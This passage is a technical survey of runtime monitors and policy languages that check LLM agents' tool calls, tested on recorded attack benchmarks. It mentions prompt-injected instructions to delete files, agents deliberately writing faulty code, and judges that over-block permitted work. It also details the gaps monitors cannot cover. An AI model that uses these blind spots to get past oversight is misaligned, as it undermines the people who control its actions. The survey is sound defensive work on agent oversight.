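Tether runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them, the file changes become permanent and the proxy forwards the requests. If not, Tether discards the temporary copy and any requests the proxy is still holding.

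In the paper's example, an agent may upload status reports but not a file with the company's server inventory:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, which has the label "public". Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over `report.txt`. Tether allows the copy and changes the label to "sensitive".
3. The agent runs the first command again. Tether now blocks the upload.

The label follows the data through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with monitors based on event histories, including AWS's, where a rule has to reconstruct the data's path and can cover only a fixed number of steps. This criticism applies more to Dogwood, which has three operators per policy, than to VeriMon, whose recursive definitions can follow longer paths.

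Tether also keeps a label for the agent's own context. Copying the inventory with a command does not change that label, but if the agent reads the file's contents, Tether marks its context and everything it writes afterwards as sensitive. Tether is similarly cautious about programs. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it did not.

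Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. They used the same policy throughout and changed only the initial labels for each task.

| Benchmark | Attack runs | Harmless runs | In-scope attacks blocked | In-scope harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages leave out runs that depend on things Tether cannot trace, such as database queries and background programs. Tether can detect and block these calls, but that would also block legitimate uses. The percentages also leave out attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as an agent deliberately writing faulty code. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the labels work where tracing works, but it is not an estimate of how many attacks a deployed system would stop.

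Tether's state consists of labels and the agent's privilege level, without timestamps or totals. It suits a rule like R3 for files and commands, but R1 and the one-hour limit in R4 still need a monitor that tracks time and totals. AWS has also moved towards monitoring on the agent's machine. After the August release, it introduced a local engine for Dogwood, as well as Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood.

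### Agents that have only part of the history

A gateway can put all its events in one order. But when agents run in different places and communicate by messages, one may have to decide before it learns of a relevant event. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines rules over only the events that could have influenced the decision, because they happened at the same agent or a chain of messages carried news of them to it.

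In Bollig's example, one agent tests a code change, another checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The rule requires that both checks passed for this version of the code and that no later failure is visible to the Committer. If the testing agent reports a pass and then finds a failure, but the second report is still on its way when the Committer decides, the Committer's monitor allows the merge. A monitor with a single log ordered by sending time would block it, but the Committer would have to wait to consult that log.

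Each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events from each agent it has received reports of, directly or through other agents. Suppose the pass is the testing agent's second event and the failure is its third. The Committer's entry for the testing agent is 2, so its monitor uses the pass. If the security agent has already received the failure and then sends the Committer a message, that message raises the entry to 3 and includes the newer test status. The Committer's monitor then blocks the merge, even though the testing agent's own report has not arrived.

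Bollig proves that the value each monitor computes locally matches the formal definition of the rule, and has checked the core of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The stored truth values take space proportional to the number of agents times the number of subformulas, however long the run lasts, but the counters in the vector clock grow with the number of events.

This approach can prevent an agent from relying on a test result for the wrong version, or on an approval after its revocation notice has arrived. It cannot stop an irreversible action while the revocation notice is still in transit. For a deletion under R4, the agent should therefore check the approval's current status with the approval system just before it acts, and that system should reserve the approval until the deletion finishes.

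A shared spending cap has the same problem. If two gateways each authorise a transfer of 3,000 from account A at the same moment, both comply with R1 judging only by their own histories, so they still need a common total or fixed allowances.

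## Testing a policy before it blocks anything

A policy needs two kinds of test before it blocks calls. Running it on traces with known verdicts catches formulas that don't match the rule their owner had in mind. A trial period in which the monitor only logs its verdicts shows how much harmless work the policy would interrupt, which can be a lot. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed general rules over AgentDojo's recorded runs, the rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

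### Translating written rules

Many organisations already have their rules in prose. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that translates such rules into Dogwood. The customer supplies the document and a schema that lists each tool's name, inputs and outputs. The service then works in four steps:

1. It splits compound sentences into single rules.
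2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. It translates the rest.
4. A compiler checks that each policy parses and that every name in it exists in the schema. If the compiler rejects a policy, the service tries again with the error messages, for a limited number of rounds.

Someone has to read the list of rules set aside in the second step, because nothing enforces them. The rule "Act in the customer's best financial interest" sets no condition on any call. A rule to redact a Social Security number requires changing a call, and the policy engine can only permit or deny one. Dogwood cannot represent weekdays or holidays, so it cannot ban wire transfers at weekends.

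AWS gives no accuracy figure for the translations and tells customers to compare each policy with the sentence it came from. The compiler cannot make that comparison, so it would not detect a mistake like the one in VIGIL's test, where the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes.

The examples in AWS's post, which come from a customer-service agent at a bank, show that a clearly written rule can still leave details unspecified. One rule blocks a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above 50,000 dollars. It doesn't specify whether failed transfers count or whether each account has its own total. The translated policy counts requested transfers, whether or not they succeed, and keeps one total across all accounts in the session. Another rule caps refunds at 2,500 dollars, and the policy compares the tool's `amount` with 2500.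 If the tool takes amounts in cents, the actual cap is 25 dollars.

A third rule requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above 500 dollars. The translation faithfully ties the approval to the disputed charge and makes it valid for 30 minutes. But the written rule itself has a gap, because one approval covers any number of refunds on that charge within the 30 minutes, and two refunds of 500 dollars need no approval.

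AWS's explanation of a fourth policy conflicts with its documentation. The policy limits each account to three refund attempts an hour by counting `request` events. According to the post, a denied refund counts as an attempt, but according to the documentation of temporal policies, the gateway records a `request` only when it authorises a call. Suppose an agent asks for a refund of 3,000 dollars, which the refund cap denies, and then for three refunds of 100 dollars on the same account within an hour. The last refund is denied if the first one counts as an attempt and allowed if it doesn't. A customer can run these four calls to find out which description is correct.

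### Permissions that never apply

A policy can match its sentence exactly and still fail in combination with others. The post prints six policies for the bank's agent, two `permit` rules for refunds and transfers and four `forbid` rules. A transfer requires a successful identity check on the same account in the previous 15 minutes, but none of the six policies permits the identity-check tool. The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, so with only these six loaded, every identity check would fail and no transfer could go through. The agent also could not file a dispute or ask for an approval.

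The author should fix this by permitting the three missing tools by name. A plain `permit` for every tool would allow too much, as it did with the looked-up-account policy. The agent could then make transfers without an identity check and issue refunds outside business hours.

Conflicting rules can also make a task impossible to finish, because `forbid` always takes precedence. For example, one rule might require an email to the customer before a refund, while another forbids email once the agent has read the customer's complaint. Neither rule looks wrong on its own. A test that runs a complete legitimate task with the whole policy set loaded will reveal both kinds of problem.

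### Comparing policies automatically

For standard Cedar rules, a solver can find some of these mistakes without test cases. It can determine whether a new version allows any request that the old one denied, as in the earlier bulk-discount example. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

Two versions of a temporal policy are harder to compare than two Cedar policies because they may disagree only after a long series of events, while Cedar policies that differ must disagree on some single request. For MFOTL in general, no algorithm can decide whether two formulas always agree, because the logic includes first-order logic, where the same question is undecidable. A team can still run both versions on the same traces, which can reveal differences but can't prove that there are none.

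Some analysis may still be possible because each temporal condition reaches Cedar as a context field. An analyst could in principle treat that field as an unknown yes-or-no value and analyse the rest. In the bank example, this would show that the plain `permit` allows transfers whether or not an identity check took place. It would not reveal a mistake inside the temporal condition, such as a window of 15 hours instead of 15 minutes.

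NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons: Cedar is an open industry standard, it offers a path to temporal policies, and policy comparison is decidable, meaning that a program can always work out the answer. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies such comparisons to permission changes in long-running agents, where people cannot review every change by hand. OpenShell does not have temporal policies yet, so NVIDIA is starting with the part it can analyse.

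A deployer can follow the same order within one policy set. Rules that need only the pending call should stay in standard Cedar, in a file that the solver can check separately. Only rules that depend on history need temporal conditions, and these rules need more testing.

Automated reasoning can also help block calls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight uses it to enforce a company's policies on agents and stop tool calls that violate them.

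### Traces with known verdicts

A good way to test a temporal rule is to start with a trace whose verdict is obvious and change one thing at a time. For R4, the starting trace can be an approval of r7 at minute 40 followed by the deletion of r7 at minute 90, which R4 allows.

| Change | Altered trace | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Move the approval out of the window | Approval at minute 20 | violation |
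| Move the approval to the edge of the window | Approval at minute 30 | fine |
| Change the record | Approval of r8 instead of r7 | violation |
| Reverse the order | Deletion at minute 40, approval at minute 90 | violation |
| Add an unrelated event | Contact lookup at minute 60 | fine |
| Duplicate an event | Same approval logged twice | fine |

Kekatos and colleagues tested MonPoly with these six kinds of change, and it gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces, about half of them violations, that they generated for seven rules. They wrote the traces to fit the formulas, so the perfect scores show that MonPoly evaluates its operators correctly, but not that the formulas capture the right rules. To test that, someone who has not seen the formula should write the expected verdicts from the prose version of the rule.

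Rules that count need extra test cases. If the log delivers one transfer twice, R1's total should stay the same, but a second transfer of the same amount should raise it. A suite with only one of these cases could pass a formula that drops every repeated amount or one that counts every delivery.

Every rule also needs a test trace that violates it, because a broken rule reports no violations, just as a working rule does when the agent complies. The "ack" mistake in Kekatos and colleagues' name matching disabled rules in this way. It counted 595 calls to two Slack tools for inviting and removing users as approvals, and each one disabled the rules for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected the mistake, the rules flagged 63.9% of successful Slack attacks, up from 40.3%. Test traces should therefore use the gateway's own log format and its exact tool names.

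The suite stays useful after the first release. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes using temporal assertions about an agent's actions as regression tests, which check that an update, such as a change of language model, has not broken anything. Tests that match the agent's text are less reliable because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

### Running in log-only mode

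AWS's gateway has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that evaluates and logs each decision but lets the call run. Operators can use it to see how often ordinary work breaks a rule, which test traces can't show, before they switch to `ENFORCE`. AWS offers this mode for temporal policies too.

A log-only trial can report too many violations of a spending cap. On the running trace, the transfer at minute 30 breaks R1, but the money still leaves the account because nothing is blocked. The transfer at minute 1450 then brings the 24-hour total for account A to 6,000, and the monitor logs a second violation. If the guardrail had blocked the earlier transfer, the total would have been 4,000 and the later one would have passed. Replaying the log without the calls that the guardrail would have blocked corrects the count, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

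The trial has to cover enough runs to measure a low false alarm rate. If a rule raises no alarms in n harmless runs, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 harmless runs without an alarm. The runs also have to resemble the agent's later work. For example, a trial that ends before the monthly payroll gives little evidence of whether a payment rule would raise false alarms on payroll.

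### Five general rules on recorded attacks

A team without its own logs can get a first estimate by replaying published agent runs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, attack chains from STAC and records from R-Judge, a set of agent interactions labelled safe or unsafe. No agent or language model ran during the study. A program classified each recorded tool call by keywords in the tool's name, such as "delete" or "purge" for destructive calls, and the monitor then checked the resulting events.

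Each of the five rules requires earlier approval for a risky kind of action. The violation formula for destructive actions is `destructive(a) and not once approved(a)`. The table gives the results on AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and no defence.

| Action that needs approval | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, cancel or purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Switch off a protection | 0% | 0% |
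| Move or commit money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Send or share outside | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Change a setting or operate a device | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rule about protections never fired because AgentDojo has no tools for switching them off. Together, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs. Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% interval for the benign firing rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. On STAC, the rules flagged the final, harmful call in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. Most of the other chains ended in actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the benign firing rate.

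The averages hide large differences between AgentDojo's four suites:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules caught nearly every attack but also flagged 19 of 24 harmless runs, because a banking agent's normal job is to move money. Depending on which of 22 models drove the agent, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

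A guardrail can block a harmful call at the last moment, but an alarm that goes to a reviewer has to come early enough for them to act.

| First alarm | AgentDojo, 1,931 successful attacks | STAC, 483 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an AgentDojo alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call, which leaves a reviewer little time unless the agent waits. Some early alarms may also have come from legitimate steps, because an attacked run usually includes the user's own task and the rules flag the user's payment as well as the attacker's. STAC's alarms come late because the calls in its chains look harmless until the last one.

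### Why the figures say little about temporal logic

The formulas check whether an approval came before a risky action, but AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals. The formulas therefore flag every risky action, and keyword rules would have done just as well. Approvals are also rare in STAC, where Kekatos and colleagues found an approval-like tool call in only 6 of 483 chains. So the 70.1% is mostly the share of successful attacks that used a tool with a risky name, and the 29.3% is the share of harmless tasks that needed such a tool.

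The results depend on how the program sorts the tools, even when the formulas stay the same. The researchers labelled 54 tools by hand, and the keywords gave the same main class for 47 of them. Using the hand labels where the two differed raised the share of successful attacks flagged to 79.9% and the benign firing rate to 43.9%. A stricter mapping, which ignored any tool that matched several classes, gave 69.0% and 26.0%.

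These figures are a useful baseline for a simple rule that flags risky actions, but they are not evidence for or against rules like R1 or R4, which would have behaved differently on traces with approvals and times. The provenance rules the researchers tested on the same runs do depend on earlier events, and raised fewer false alarms.

### How many alarms reach a person

When attacks are rare, a benign firing rate of 29.3% makes nearly every alarm false. Suppose a firm's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 10 of them contain a successful attack. At the rates from AgentDojo, the rules would flag 7 of the 10 attacks and 2,927 of the 9,990 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, the reviews would take 98 hours a day, or about 12 people working full time.

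| Runs with a successful attack | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 2,927 | 0.24% |
| 1% | 70 | 2,901 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 701 | 2,637 | 21% |

In the first row, the benign firing rate would have to fall to about 0.07% before half of the alarms were real. Catching all ten attacks instead of seven would barely change the share of alarms that are real. A team that wants fewer wasted reviews should therefore reduce false alarms first.

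Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to sort runs for human review rather than to block them. Even that seems too optimistic for a firm with few attacks, unless reviewers look only at a sample or the alarm is one signal among several. Blocking would be worse, because it would interrupt more than a quarter of all harmless runs. A firm should do the calculation with its own rates, because the result depends heavily on the mix of tasks. With AgentDojo's rate for travel, the same firm would get about 1,100 false alarms a day, and with the rate for banking, about 7,900.

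### Benchmarks with no turn for approval

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge have no timestamps, so nobody can use them as they stand to test a 24-hour cap or an approval that expires. Approvals are also missing, and better software for reading the logs can't recover them. To approve a proposal, the user needs a turn after the agent makes it, but in every AgentDojo run the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone.

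Users in STAC do get further turns. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages instead of the tool names, they found clear permission in 39 of the 483 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3. The attacks work by inserting that step without going back to the user.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data.

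| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with approval before the harmful or data-changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |
| Labels for successful attacks | Yes | Attacks only | No |

The τ-bench share was between 46.5% and 65.4% for each combination of two domains and two models, so no single domain or model explains it. In all 1,039 of these runs, the permission followed a turn in which the agent had written to the user without calling a tool, as expected if the user was answering a proposal. But the search matched only permission-granting language. It didn't check that the user had approved the same order or amount that the agent then changed, and R4 depends on that match.

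τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many a rule would catch. The researchers would like a benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels. Until one exists, a deployer who wants to test R4 has to write the traces by hand or collect them from a log-only trial.

### What each event should record

The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose for each event would make most of these tests possible. The software that runs the tools already has all twelve when it makes a call, so recording them adds little overhead.

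| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Windows and deadlines in R1, R2 and R4 |
| Tool, action | Deciding which rules apply |
| Object, recipient | Matching the record in R4 and the address in R3 |
| Source, trust domain | Deciding in R3 whether an address came from a trusted place |
| Actor, approval identifier | Who approved a deletion, and which approval it used |
| Session identifier | Which history a rule may read |
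| State before, state after | What the call changed |

The three benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or the recipient. They lack timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, trust domains and both state fields.

The twelve fields lack three that R1 needs: the amount, a call identifier and the outcome. A monitor needs the amount to add up transfers, the identifier to tell equal transfers apart, and the outcome to exclude transfers that the guardrail blocked. If the state fields held account balances, the monitor could calculate the amount from the change in balance, but two simultaneous transfers would make that change hard to interpret. A team that records its own traces should add all three fields.

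### When the harm is in the meaning

Better traces do not help the rules detect harm that lies in what a text says. In R-Judge, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe cases involve leaked private information, misinformation or dangerous advice. A call that sends such a message has the same structure as one that sends a harmless message. In about 29% of STAC's chains, the harm also lies in the text, and the rules can flag these chains only because the agent sends or shares something.

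Some of R-Judge's unsafe records break a rule about earlier events. In one, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules missed it, and the keyword list counts tool names that contain "grant" as approvals. MonPoly caught it with a specific rule that permanent access requires earlier consent. A low detection rate can therefore mean that a rule is missing, so it is worth reading the missed cases before giving up on formal rules for a task.

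### Language models as judges

For rules about meaning, developers usually add a language model that judges each call. Google offers one in preview on its Gemini platform. According to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026), the judge compares every proposed call with the company's plain-language rules and with the user's request. If the call fails either check, it does not run, and the agent receives a denial message instead of the model's response.

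In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses at example.com. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. A Cedar rule could compare the domains but could not detect whether the email contains unreleased results. In another case, a document contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

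Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run before enforcement. The judge does not check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. It bases its decisions on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so someone has to put facts such as the date of the earnings release into the instructions. R1 is a poor fit for such a judge because it would not have access to transfers from other conversations and would have to calculate the total itself.

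Errors per call also add up over a run. A judge that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-call runs, if its errors are independent. In Xiao and colleagues' test on SOPBench, an agent under a model judge finished only 24% of its permitted tasks. A test suite for a judge should therefore include many harmless runs, each repeated several times to check whether the verdict changes.

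A policy can combine both methods by using the judgement as one condition in a formal rule. AWS shows a Dogwood policy that calls a classifier and refuses to file a dispute if the description appears to contain a Social Security number. The rule sets no confidence threshold, so it uses the classifier's default of 0.2. A rule about approvals could likewise apply only to emails that a classifier marks as confidential. The monitor would check the record, the approval and the hour exactly, while the classifier would need its own labelled examples and measured error rate.
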